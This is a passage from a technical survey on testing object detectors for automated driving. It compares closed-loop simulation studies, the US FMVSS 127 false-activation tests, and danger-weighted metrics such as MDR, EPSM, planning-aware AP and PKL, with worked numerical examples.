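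The method assumes that a classifier that is always wrong is at least as dangerous as one that is sometimes wrong. This is plausible for misses, but a braking system could also react badly when the classifier repeatedly detects and loses a car.

It's also less clear what "always wrong" means for a detector that draws boxes. If it means returning no boxes, which is the obvious choice, the region covers only misses. A box that puts a car in the wrong lane could still cause a collision from a starting point outside that region.

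### Results for an emergency braking system

The braking system that Dreossi and colleagues tested uses radar for distances up to 30 m. Beyond that, it relies on the camera and the classifier, which can switch it into a warning mode before it brakes. The tests covered starting speeds up to 40 mph (64 km/h) and starting distances up to 60 m, with a stationary car ahead. The system had to keep the distance to this car above zero. By the minimum rule from Section 1, the robustness value is the smallest distance during the run.

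To find the network's errors, the researchers described each image by the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness, all on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran the network on 1,000 images spread evenly over these settings and interpolated the results to map where it fails. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, did well when the car was in one of the two lanes but often overlooked cars in the middle of the road. On 300 further images, the map's predictions differed from AlexNet's actual results in 8.7% of cases, so a tester has to check each suspected error with the network itself.

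These are the closed-loop results for AlexNet:

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Image | Robustness value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 40 m | car in the middle, overlooked | −24.60 | collision |
| 27 mph (43 km/h) | 45 m | car in the middle, overlooked | −23.86 | collision |
| 27 mph (43 km/h) | 45 m | car on the right, recognised | 9.09 | safe |
| 31 mph (50 km/h) | 56 m | car in the middle, overlooked | −24.38 | collision |
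| 31 mph (50 km/h) | 56 m | car on the left, recognised | 12.41 | safe |
| 24 mph (39 km/h) | 35 m | harmless error | 7.40 | safe |
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 45 m | harmless error | 7.67 | safe |
| 28 mph (45 km/h) | 50 m | harmless error | 9.93 | safe |

The runs at 27 and 31 mph are the best evidence that the errors caused the collisions. At each speed, the distance stayed the same, and the vehicle crashed only when the network failed to detect the car.

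If the negative values are in metres, like the starting distances, the simulated vehicle ended up almost 25 m beyond the car's position. The simulation evidently continued after the impact, so the size of a negative value doesn't directly measure how severe the crash was.

A classifier that stays wrong throughout the approach causes a collision from every starting point in the region of uncertainty. A harmless error must therefore lie outside this region, unless the network recognised the car in a later image or the sampling placed the region's edge slightly inaccurately.

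The collision at 25 mph is also surprising. A vehicle that reacts within 1 s and brakes at 6 m/s² stops from that speed in 22 m, so a radar with a range of 30 m should be enough. From 31 mph, the same vehicle stops in just under 30 m. The modelled system must react later or brake more gently than this, and a better braking system might have avoided all three collisions with the same network.

In another test, Inception-v3, a classifier from 2015, missed a car 4.88 m away, although it recognised the car in most similar images. The braking system does not use the classifier's output at this distance, so there was a collision at every starting speed from 4 to 40 mph, as with a perfect classifier. Counting every run with both an error and a collision would include these runs, although the error had no effect.

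Dreossi and colleagues also used Udacity's driving simulator to test a braking system that detected cows with a camera. The detection network had an accuracy of 95% on validation images. They skipped the region of uncertainty, searched directly for cow images that the network got wrong, and ran simulations with them. Most of these runs ended in a collision. The system had no radar to make up for a miss at short range.

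### Collisions soon after a sensor error

The requirements R2 and R3 that Section 6 took from Tuncali and colleagues apply to the perception system. Their study also includes requirements for the whole vehicle. R1 is that the ego vehicle must never collide with any object. R4 is that a collision must not follow soon after a sensor error:

$$R4=\Box\,\neg\Big(\Box_{[0,t_1]}\big(\neg\text{coll}\wedge W\wedge(\neg D\vee E>\varepsilon)\big)\;\wedge\;\Diamond_{(t_1,t_2]}\,\text{coll}\Big)$$

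"coll" means that the ego vehicle is colliding with the object. The other symbols are the same as in R3. A run violates R4 if the system misses or badly misplaces a visible object for a time t₁, and the ego vehicle then hits that object within t₂ of the start of the error.

In their first scenario, a pedestrian crosses the road in front of a parked car. The ego vehicle drives at 10 to 30 m/s, and its only sensor is a camera, with SqueezeDet as the detector. The tests varied the speeds, the model of the parked car, and the colours of the car and the pedestrian's clothes.

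The researchers used a covering array of 195 tests, a small set that includes every combination of values for any two settings and for any three of the most important ones. For each requirement, they then ran up to 300 more simulations, starting from the tests that had come closest to failing.

| Requirement | Violations in 195 tests | Further violations found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| R1: no collision | 67 | 5 |
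| R2: detect visible objects in time | 65 | 8 |
| R4: no collision soon after a sensor error | 67 | 12 |

Of the 195 tests, 67 ended in a collision and 65 had a late detection, so about a third violated each of R1 and R2. These totals don't show how many of the tests with a late detection also ended in a collision, which could be any number from 0 to 65.

By definition, a run can violate R4 only if it contains a collision, so any run that violates R4 also violates R1. Each requirement was violated in 67 of the 195 tests, so if both checks covered the same objects, the same 67 tests failed both. In that case, every collision came soon after a period of poor detection.

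That still doesn't mean that poor detection caused the collisions. We would also need to know how often equally long periods of poor detection occurred in the other 128 tests. If the detector did just as badly in most of those, the link is weak evidence of a cause. Tuncali and colleagues describe an R4 violation as a correlation.

A violation can also occur when no detector could have prevented the collision. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 72 km/h. Even if the vehicle brakes immediately at 6 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at 46 km/h. If the detector misses the pedestrian for the first 0.3 s, the vehicle hits the pedestrian at 55 km/h, 1.1 s after they step out. With t₁ = 0.3 s and t₂ = 2 s, only the second run violates R4, although the error only made the collision worse and didn't cause it.

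R4 can also miss real causes of a collision. In an example from Section 6, a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s hit a stationary car at 43 km/h because the system detected the car 0.4 s too late. With a reaction time of 1 s, the impact comes 4.4 s after the car appears. If t₂ is 2 s, the run doesn't violate R4, although an earlier detection would have prevented the collision.

A better way to check whether detection errors caused a collision is to repeat the run with perfect detections, as in the first step of Dreossi and colleagues' method. If the vehicle then avoids the collision, the errors caused it. Tian and colleagues use the same idea when they compare runs with and without a sensor fault (Section 4).

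R4 is still useful for filtering a long list of collisions. In a second scenario, the ego vehicle turns left at a junction while an oncoming car runs a red light. Collisions are easy to find, but in many of them the other car is too fast to avoid. Tuncali and colleagues therefore searched for violations of R4 instead of R1, and found one after 58 simulations with camera, radar and lidar all active.

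They also published images from a run in which the system misjudged an oncoming car's position, predicted no collision and braked too late. (The paper is inconsistent about which scenario and requirement these images belong to.)

### Needless braking

A false positive can make the vehicle brake for something that isn't there, which is often called phantom braking. Whether this is dangerous depends largely on the traffic behind. For example, if a false box makes the ego vehicle brake at 6 m/s² for 1 s, the vehicle slows by 6 m/s. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 s and brakes just as hard for just as long. The gap between the vehicles shrinks by the lost speed times the reaction time, which is 9 m, so they collide if the gap was 8 m but not if it was 30 m.

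R1 counts only the run with the 8 m gap as a failure. For needless braking that doesn't end in a collision, Tuncali and colleagues have a separate requirement, R5:

$$R5=\Box\Big(\neg\Box_{[0,t_1]}(B\wedge\neg FC)\;\wedge\;\neg\big(B^{\downarrow}\wedge\Diamond_{(0,t_2]}(B^{\downarrow}\wedge\Diamond_{(0,t_2]}B^{\downarrow})\big)\Big)$$

B means that the vehicle is using more than half of its available braking force, and B↓ is the moment it stops doing so. FC means that a collision will occur if everyone keeps their present speed and rate of turning. The first half of R5 forbids hard braking for a time t₁ while FC is false. The second half forbids hard braking to end three times with at most t₂ from each ending to the next.

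In the published example, the simulator calculated FC from the true positions of the vehicles. If it had used the detector's boxes instead, a false box that made a collision seem likely would have made FC true, and the resulting braking would have counted as necessary.

The scenario for R5 is a junction where the ego vehicle and an oncoming car both turn left. They briefly move towards each other, which can trigger the brakes although a collision is unlikely. With t₁ = 0.6 s and t₂ = 0.5 s, the search found a violation in 232 simulations. The vehicle released its brakes at 5.46, 5.60 and 5.85 s. During the period shown, the predicted distance between the cars never fell below the limit of 0.5 m, so no hard braking was necessary. But each burst of braking lasted less than 0.6 s, so the run violated only the second half of R5.

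R5 permits some needless braking, since a vehicle that uses 49% of its braking force until it stops on an empty road meets the requirement. It also prohibits some necessary braking. A vehicle that avoids a real collision by braking in three short bursts violates R5, because the second half of the requirement doesn't take FC into account.

### False activation in the US braking standard

US regulators also define false activation by what the vehicle does. In May 2024, NHTSA, the US road safety agency, published a rule that requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and other light vehicles. The rule is known as FMVSS 127, and the current text is on eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. It includes two tests for false activation:

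- In the steel plate test, the vehicle drives towards a plate lying flat on the road, like those that cover holes during roadworks. The plate is 2.4 m wide, 3.7 m long and 2.5 cm thick.
- In the pass-through test, it drives between two stationary dummy cars, which stand side by side with 4.5 m between their nearest front wheels.

The vehicle approaches the obstacle at 80 km/h in daylight, both with and without the driver braking. It fails if its peak deceleration is at least 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) higher than the driver's braking alone would produce. When the driver brakes, the braking begins 1.1 s before the vehicle reaches the obstacle and normally produces 0.4 g, so the peak must stay below about 0.65 g.

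The detector's output isn't part of the pass criteria. If the detector puts a box on the steel plate but the vehicle doesn't brake, the vehicle passes. A false warning to the driver isn't a failure either. Under the standard, a missed detection also counts only if it keeps the vehicle from stopping in time. The vehicle must stop without any help from the driver before it touches a stationary dummy car, at any test speed from 10 to 80 km/h.

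The pass-through test shows how a box can count as correct and still cause needless braking. A vehicle 1.8 m wide has about 1.35 m of space on each side as it passes between the dummies. If the detector places one dummy 1.5 m too close to the middle, the box reaches into the vehicle's path. This box matches the dummy under the nuScenes rule with a 2 m limit (Section 2), so a component-level test would report no error. An IoU threshold of 0.5, measured from above, would reject the box.

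The US limit and R5 also differ on how much braking is acceptable. The table assumes an empty road and a vehicle that can brake at up to 1 g, so half its braking force gives 0.5 g.

| Needless braking | R5 with t₁ = 0.6 s | US limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 g for 2 s | pass | pass |
| 0.4 g for 2 s | pass | fail |
| 0.8 g for 0.3 s | pass | fail |
| 0.8 g for 1 s | fail | fail |

The US limit is stricter here, but it doesn't restrict how long the braking lasts. Braking at 0.24 g for 2 s slows a vehicle from 80 to 63 km/h, which a driver following closely would notice.

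The tests also cover very few of the situations in which a camera-based system might falsely detect an object. The road has to be dry and free of overhead signs and bridges, and testers may not drive towards or away from a low sun. In one of the simulated images from Tuncali and colleagues, SqueezeDet labelled part of a shadow as a vehicle. A detector that often made this mistake could pass both US tests. A scenario-based test could apply the same deceleration limit to thousands of other scenes.

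The rule applies to most vehicles built from 1 September 2029, but that date may change. The carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, announced in *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) that it had sued to have the rule repealed. The court put the case on hold in February 2025, and it was still on hold in spring 2026, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

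On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date for its automatic emergency braking mandate to 1 September 2031. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites as one reason preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking, so manufacturers and researchers can comment on these parts of the rule too.

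### Should an error count if nothing happens?

The main argument for a system-level definition is that people care about how the vehicle drives, and a vehicle can tolerate many wrong boxes. Radar may detect a car that the camera misses, a tracker may fill a gap between detections, or the wrong box may be on a car that the vehicle will never meet. A list of component-level failures mixes such errors with the ones that kill people. System-level requirements are also easier to agree on. Hardly anyone disputes that a vehicle shouldn't hit a parked car, whereas the matching rules in Section 2 differ on what counts as a correct box.

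The main objection is that an error may be harmless only by luck. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a white car standing in the road ahead. In one run, the detector repeatedly missed the car, but the ego vehicle steered around it. The researchers then kept the colours, car models and fog setting fixed and searched over two vehicles' starting positions and a pedestrian's speed. In one of the new runs, the detector missed the white car again and the ego vehicle hit it from behind. A strict system-level test would count the misses as a failure only in the second run, though the detector had much the same problem in both.

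Whether a detection error causes a system-level failure also depends on the rest of the vehicle. In the simple example at the start of this section, a vehicle whose classifier never works can still stop in time from 50 km/h because its radar has a range of 30 m. With a range of 20 m, the highest speed from which it can stop in time drops to 38 km/h. If the vehicle is travelling at 45 km/h and its classifier misses a car, the error is harmless with the 30 m radar but causes a collision with the 20 m radar. A team that recorded only system-level failures would have to test the detector again after changing the radar, the brakes or the planner.

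System-level tests also find collisions that have nothing to do with detection. Tuncali and colleagues (2019) point out that a search that controls the other traffic will steer it into the ego vehicle. They suggest applying R1 only to stationary objects, or stating when the vehicle should be able to avoid a collision.

The 2018 study instead searches for "glancing" cases, in which the vehicle only just hits something at low speed or only just misses it. It minimises the absolute value of the robustness value to bring it as close to zero as possible. These cases are useful to engineers because a slightly earlier detection might have changed the outcome. But the search also passes over some of the worst avoidable failures, because their robustness values can be far below zero. This can happen when the detector never finds a parked lorry and the vehicle hits it at full speed.

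A more practical objection to scenario tests is that they are slow. The 195 tests of the pedestrian scenario took 2 hours and 10 minutes, or 40 s each. A detector can process hundreds of single images in 40 s, so a component-level test can cover far more scenes.

The best compromise is to search for detector errors first, then run each promising scene twice in a closed loop, once with the real detector and once with perfect detections from the simulator. The four possible outcomes for collisions are:

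| With perfect detections | With the real detector | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| safe | collision | the detector's errors caused the collision |
| collision | collision | better detection alone would not have prevented it, though the impact speeds may differ |
| safe | safe | any errors were harmless with this vehicle, at this speed |
| collision | safe | the errors helped by chance, for example when a false box slowed the vehicle before a pedestrian stepped out |

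The two runs must be identical apart from the detections. If the simulator has random elements, the tester needs to repeat each run several times and compare how often the vehicle crashes. For needless braking, the tester can compare peak deceleration instead of collisions.

Only the scenes in the first row are system-level detection failures. The tester should still keep the scenes in which an error did no harm, together with the speed, the distance and the detector's boxes. When the team changes the controller or a sensor, it should rerun these scenes first.

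## Weighting errors by danger without simulating the drive

Closed-loop tests take a lot of computing time. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, needed three days to run one detector through a set of simulated routes, but only about four minutes to calculate scores from its boxes. Several metrics therefore use the boxes and the motion of the vehicles to estimate how dangerous an error is, without simulating what the ego vehicle does next.

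### Three errors at 54 km/h

Suppose the ego vehicle drives straight ahead at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and the detector makes three errors. It misses a car parked 40 m to the side, misses a stationary car 40 m ahead in the same lane, and returns a box 20 m ahead for a stationary car that doesn't exist (a phantom). In a box count, each counts as one error.

Two simple quantities tell them apart. Time to collision is the distance R to the object divided by the closing speed Δv. Required deceleration is the constant braking that just avoids contact if the vehicle reacts after a time t:

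$$a=\frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(R-\Delta v\,t)}$$

With a reaction time of 0.3 s, the results are:

| Error | Time to collision | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Missed parked car, 40 m to the side | none | 0 |
| Missed stationary car, 40 m ahead | 2.7 s | 3.2 m/s² |
| Phantom car, 20 m ahead | 1.3 s | 7.3 m/s² |

The vehicle needs to brake at 3.2 m/s² for the missed car but may fail to, and it may brake at 7.3 m/s² for the phantom for no reason. A score that weights errors only by distance would treat the two missed cars as equally serious.

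The result depends on the assumed reaction time. With the 1 s used in Section 5, avoiding the missed car ahead requires braking at 4.5 m/s² instead of 3.2 m/s², and no car could brake hard enough to avoid the phantom.

### Errors measured in braking and steering

Kaul and colleagues use this formula to score whole tracks of errors. They match boxes to objects by centre distance, with a limit of 2 m, and link the errors on one object across frames. They then calculate three scores:

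- Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is the highest required deceleration at any moment while the detector misses an object. It also takes the object's own acceleration into account.
- False Speed Reduction (FSR) is the duration of a phantom multiplied by the average deceleration it would demand. It estimates how much speed the vehicle would lose for nothing.
- Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA) is the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object.

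If the vehicle has to move sideways by Δy and has a time T left after reacting, the last score is

$$\text{LEA}=\frac{2\,|\Delta y|}{T^2}$$

Two cars 1.8 m wide need 2.3 m between their centres to leave a 0.5 m margin between them. At constant speed, the vehicle in the example could steer around the missed car with a lateral acceleration of 0.8 m/s², which is a gentle lane change. Steering around the phantom would take 4.3 m/s².

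Kaul and colleagues call a miss critical if its MDR is at least 4 m/s² and a phantom critical if its FSR is at least 2.5 m/s. The missed car 40 m ahead is therefore not critical yet. If the vehicle keeps its speed, a second later the distance is 25 m and the required deceleration is 5.5 m/s², so the miss is critical if the detector still hasn't found the car.

Whether a phantom counts as critical can depend on the dataset's frame rate. The example phantom gets an FSR of 0.7 m/s if it appears in a single frame of Argoverse 2, a driving dataset with ten annotated frames per second. In nuScenes, which has two, a single frame counts as half a second, so the same phantom gets an FSR of 3.6 m/s and is critical.

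Two recorded errors show how the scores work on long tracks. In a nuScenes recording, a phantom stayed about 20 m ahead of the vehicle for 19 s. The required braking never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but the phantom's FSR reached 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). In an Argoverse 2 recording, the detector BEVFusion missed a real car in the ego vehicle's lane for about 16 s. The MDR peaked at 2.4 m/s², so the miss was not critical. The required deceleration stayed low because the recording vehicle slowed down and stopped behind the car, whereas a vehicle that relied on this detector might not have slowed down at all.

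### What share of errors is critical

Kaul and colleagues report that 65 to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds. The range is wider in their detailed counts, which separate cars from trucks and cover three detection systems and two datasets. In those counts, 19 to 32% of misses were critical, compared with 0.3 to 13% of phantom detections.

These shares depend on a filter that determines which errors get a score. The filter checks whether the ego vehicle and the object could collide within 5 s if both accelerated, braked or swerved within certain limits. It represents the positions each vehicle could reach as an ellipse that grows over time. After 4.6 s, the ellipse extends about 22 m to each side, so the filter can treat a collision between two vehicles 40 m apart as possible.

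This affects the parked car in the example. When it is 50 m ahead along the road and 40 m to the side, the ellipses overlap within 5 s. MDR uses only the distance along the road, so it gives the car a required deceleration of 2.5 m/s² even though the car is far from the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues found the same problem. About 90% of the critical misses of cars on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path, and the typical sideways distance was more than 20 m.

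They also tried a stricter filter, which predicts one path for each vehicle and checks whether the two boxes touch.

| Errors on nuScenes, all three systems | Total | Critical, wide filter | Critical, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 12,656 | 2,946 (23%) | 47 (0.4%) |
| Phantoms | 118,050 | 12,562 (11%) | 99 (0.1%) |

The strict filter can overlook a collision caused by someone changing course. The true share of dangerous errors is probably between the two results, but the results differ by a factor of about 60 for misses and more than 100 for phantoms. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find errors worth a closer look, not to certify safety.

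Some of the formulas also give unrealistic values. The worst phantom had an FSR of 200 m/s, or 720 km/h of lost speed, which is the maximum deceleration of 10 m/s² multiplied by 20 s. Any car would have stopped long before then. FSR also averages the deceleration only over frames that require braking, then multiplies that average by the phantom's whole duration. A phantom that lasts 10 s and requires braking at 2 m/s² for only 1 s gets an FSR of 20 m/s instead of 2 m/s.

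MDR can overstate the danger of missing a braking car. Suppose the ego vehicle and a car 20 m ahead are both driving at 15 m/s, and the detector misses the car as it starts to brake at 4 m/s². Time to collision doesn't capture the danger because the gap isn't closing yet, so including the car's acceleration is an improvement. But the published equations let the car continue to decelerate after it has stopped, as if it were reversing. They give an MDR of just over 4 m/s², which is critical, while the braking required is about 2.6 m/s².

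### Scoring misses by the likely injury

Required deceleration is the same for a lorry and a cyclist at the same distance and speed. The metric in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk et al., first published in 2020 and posted online again in December 2025) also accounts for who would be hurt.

Its starting point is an ordinary quality score for the detector. With G for the number of real objects, this is

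$$S_D=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{FN+FP}{G}+\text{average IoU of the matches}\right)$$

The method then predicts where every object will be during the time the ego vehicle needs to brake to a stop, plus 10%. A missed object is critical if it comes closer than a safety distance, which the method takes from a published set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. For each critical miss, the method estimates the impact speed and assigns a factor:

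| Likely result of the collision | Factor |
|---|---|
| Almost no effect | 0.9 |
| Minor injuries | 0.75 |
| Serious injuries | 0.5 |
| Probably fatal | 0 |

The lowest factor in the frame multiplies the whole score. Another factor lowers the score for late detections. This factor starts to fall when detection takes more than 0.1 s and reaches zero when the delay equals the vehicle's braking time. The full score can also include tracking quality.

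In a scene from KITTI, the detector found five of nine objects and returned no wrong boxes, so its precision was 100% and its recall 56%. Its safety score was 0 because one of the missed objects was a cyclist on a collision course. The researchers had increased the speeds in the recording to create a collision. If the worst consequence had been a serious injury and the matches had averaged an IoU of 0.8, the score would have been 0.34.

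The factors apply only to misses. A phantom 20 m ahead lowers the score as much as one behind the vehicle, so the method can't identify the phantoms that cause needless braking.

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, present a successor from the same research group. It gives each object a criticality C, which describes how urgently the vehicle needs to detect it, and a severity I, which comes from statistical models of injuries in real crashes. Both range from 0 to 1, and their product is the object's weight w. With the objects sorted so that the worst comes first, the score is

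$$S_{obj}=1-\frac{16\,w_0+4\,w_1+w_2+\dots+w_n}{16\,c_0+4\,c_1+c_2+\dots+c_n}$$

where c is the criticality of each object. The formula makes sense only if detected objects have a weight of 0. Suppose the detector misses one car with a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.5, and finds nine others with a criticality of 0.3 each. The score is 0.59, which the authors classify as "bad". If all objects counted equally, instead of the worst counting 16 times, the score would be 0.86, or "very good". Gamerdinger and colleagues say that they based their parameters on large experiments, but they don't report a comparison of these multipliers with actual collisions.

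The formula has a side effect in scenes with few objects. If there is only one object and the detector misses it, the criticality cancels out and the score is 1 − I. Missing a distant car that the vehicle will probably never meet then lowers the score as much as missing a car directly ahead, if the severity is the same.

The published criticality formula also scores the parked car in the example too high. For objects that pass close by, it calculates one value from the time until the closest approach and another from the distance at that moment, and uses the higher of the two. The parked car is 40 m away but exactly beside the vehicle, so the time until its closest approach is zero and it gets a criticality of almost 1, as does the car ahead. Using the lower value would fix the parked car's score.

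*EPSM* combines the object score with a similar score for lane detection. It gives more weight to the worse of the two, so an object score of 0.9 and a lane score of 0.3 give 0.39 instead of their average, 0.6. A final step adjusts the result if, for example, the detected lane contains an object that the detector missed.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the metric on 159 simulated accident scenarios, using statistical models in place of real detectors. The F1 score for objects averaged 0.974, while the safety score averaged 0.552. Much of this gap comes from the lanes, since the object score alone averaged 0.697. In one scenario, the detector missed a car approaching from the left at a junction, and the object score dropped from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. This shows that the score reacts to an approaching collision, but not how often a low score leads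 to one, because the vehicles in the dataset follow fixed paths whatever the detector reports.

### Stricter rules for boxes that are too far away

Other metrics keep the usual detection scores but judge the position of each box by its effect on driving. Planning-aware average precision, which Tanaka and colleagues propose, changes the matching rule in three ways:

- An occlusion filter removes objects hidden from the ego vehicle, because they often have little effect on its plan.
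- A box can't match if its nearest surface is more than 0.5 m farther away than the real one. Planners commonly keep a margin around obstacles, and 0.5 m is the value chosen here.
- The remaining boxes match by corner distance, the average distance between the four corners of the box and those of the object. The limits are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 m.

With corner distance, the large vehicle's rotated box from Section 2 fails at all four limits, and the bicycle's fails only at 0.5 m.

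To test the metric, Tanaka and colleagues added errors to the correct boxes from nuPlan, a dataset and simulator for testing planners. They then let a planner drive with the altered boxes in a closed loop. The driving score ranges from 0 to 1.

| Error added to the boxes | Ordinary AP | Planning-aware AP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0.928 |
| 0.6 m too near, objects within 20 m | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
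| 0.6 m too far, objects within 20 m | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
| 0.6 m too near, objects beyond 20 m | 77.3 | 79.2 | 0.931 |
| 0.6 m too far, objects beyond 20 m | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |
| Heading off by 7.5° | 100 | 91.1 | 0.854 |
| Heading off by 45° | 100 | 49.7 | 0.654 |

The second and third rows support planning-aware AP. Ordinary AP is the same whether nearby boxes are too near or too far, but when they are too far, the vehicle drives worse and planning-aware AP falls sharply.

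Tanaka and colleagues write that the metric also reflects the smaller effect of errors on distant objects, but their own figures contradict this. When boxes beyond 20 m are placed too far away, planning-aware AP drops to 25.0, almost the same as for nearby boxes, while the driving score hardly changes. A heading error of 7.5° harms the driving about as much as moving nearby boxes 0.6 m farther away, but planning-aware AP is 91.1 for the heading error and 24.7 for the moved boxes. The sharp drops probably occur because 0.6 m is just over the 0.5 m margin; an error of 0.4 m would have passed.

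The choice of metric can still change which detector scores higher. On nuScenes, BEVFusion had an ordinary AP of 68.4 and CenterPoint had 56.3, but in planning-aware AP, CenterPoint scored 36.9 and BEVFusion 26.0.

Tanaka and colleagues also propose latency-aware AP, which compares each box with the object's position when the detector finishes its calculation. With a half-second delay, ordinary AP stayed at 100, latency-aware AP fell to 78.2, and the driving score fell from 0.928 to 0.898.

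*USC* measures how well a matched box covers the object from the ego vehicle's position. It multiplies two values:

$$\text{USC}=\text{IoGT}\times\text{ADR}$$

IoGT is the share of the object's ground-truth box that the predicted box covers in the camera's view. ADR compares true and predicted distances as seen from above. It is the geometric mean of the ratios of true to predicted distance, each capped at 1, for the object's nearest point and its leftmost and rightmost visible corners.

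Suppose the rear of a car is 10 m straight ahead, and a box of the right size is placed 1 m too far away. The box looks smaller than the car and covers about 83% of it, and ADR is 0.91, so USC is 0.75. If the box is 1 m too near, coverage and ADR are both 1, so USC is also 1. USC therefore doesn't penalise a box for being too near or too large, as long as it still matches the object. This makes it suitable for testing for collisions but not for needless braking.

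The strict pass-or-fail version of USC is the coverage rule from Section 2. USC applies only to matched boxes, so the researchers average it with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) to get a complete score. Half of NDS is average precision with centre-distance matching, and the other half measures errors in the position, size, heading, speed and attributes of matched boxes.

### Comparing two plans

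All the metrics so far use hand-written formulas for danger. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, instead run a planner twice on the same traffic situation, once with the detector's boxes and once with the correct ones. The more an error changes the plan, the more it counts.

Their planner is a neural network trained on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths from nuScenes. Its input is a simple map and the objects of the last 2 s. For 16 moments over the next 4 s, it divides the surrounding area into squares 0.3 m wide and gives each one the probability that the ego vehicle will be there. With p for the probabilities based on the correct boxes and q for those based on the detector's boxes, the Planning KL-Divergence (PKL) is

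$$\text{PKL}=\sum_{k=1}^{16}\sum_x p_k(x)\,\ln\frac{p_k(x)}{q_k(x)}$$

The PKL is 0 if the two plans are identical. Suppose there are only two possible positions at one moment, "drives on" and "has stopped", with probabilities of 90% and 10% when the boxes are correct. If a phantom ahead reverses these to 10% and 90%, this moment adds 1.76 to the PKL. If a phantom on the pavement changes them to 85% and 15%, it adds only 0.01.

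The planner covers 38.5 m to each side, so missing the parked car 40 m to the side has no effect. Missing the car 40 m ahead or adding the phantom would probably change the plan considerably. In the scene with the worst PKL for MEGVII, a leading detector at the time, a phantom in front of the ego vehicle made a truck seem to move backwards, and the planner predicted that the vehicle would stop. In the scene with the best PKL, the vehicle was waiting at a traffic light, and several phantom pedestrians made almost no difference.

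Philion and colleagues also took 75 scenes where PKL and NDS disagreed and asked people recruited online which of two sets of errors in the same scene was more dangerous. Of the 730 answers, 79% agreed with PKL, though some comments suggested that the participants hadn't fully understood the task. The result shows that PKL fits people's intuitions better than NDS does, but not that it predicts collisions.

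PKL also depends on how difficult the traffic is. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) found that MEGVII's average precision fell from 0.53 overall to 0.37 at night, but its PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30 (lower is better). They suggest that planning is easier at night because there are fewer objects. When the ego vehicle was stationary, PKL was only 0.13. Testers can therefore use PKL to compare two detectors on the same scenes, but not to decide whether a detector has more trouble with one scenario than with another.

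The planner's own weaknesses also affect the score. The position it rated most likely was on average 1.27 m from the real one. It doesn't receive the vehicle's route, so at a junction it may be unable to predict whether the vehicle will turn left or right. The score may then give too little weight to a missed car on the road the vehicle will take. The planner can also behave strangely with unusual inputs. When Guo and colleagues placed 10 phantom cars in a circle 3 m around the ego vehicle, PKL was 217, but with 30 phantoms it fell to 179.

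### How well the scores predict driving

Schreier and colleagues compared several scores with driving performance in a simulator. They trained eight types of lidar detector and saved each one twice, halfway through training and at the end, which gave them 16 detectors. They ran each one on 36 routes in CARLA with the same tracker and planner. They then calculated the linear correlation of each score with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic offences.

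| Score calculated from the boxes | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision, IoU of at least 0.7 | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average distance between the two plans | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Distance between the ends of the two plans | 0.703 | 0.653 |

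The plan-based scores did worse than ordinary average precision, especially for collisions. These scores resemble PKL, but they measure the distance between two planned paths instead of comparing probabilities, so the study isn't a direct test of PKL. The scores may have done worse because a change of plan isn't always dangerous. A plan that stops 5 m too early differs from the correct plan as much as one that stops 5 m too late.

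Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues suggest that this weighting favours cautious vehicles, which complete less of their routes.

The correlations in this table are based on only 16 detectors, so small differences between them mean little. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.852 runs from about 0.62 to 0.95, and the one for 0.784 runs from about 0.47 to 0.92. All the results come from one planner, and another planner might react to different errors.

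*USC* reports a similar test with 12 camera detectors. A simulated vehicle drove to a parking space while a pedestrian crossed its path, and an emergency brake stopped the vehicle if the detector found an object within braking range. Each detector completed 100 runs.

| Score | Correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| USC | 0.814 |
| Average of NDS and USC | 0.925 |

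The combined score did best, probably because USC measures how well boxes cover the objects, while NDS also includes misses. But its advantage is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap, at about 0.75 to 0.98 for 0.925 and 0.43 to 0.94 for 0.806. Ten of the twelve detectors were retrained versions of an existing one. The test involved one manoeuvre and a brake that always stopped for a detected object, so it provides little evidence about motorway driving or needless braking.

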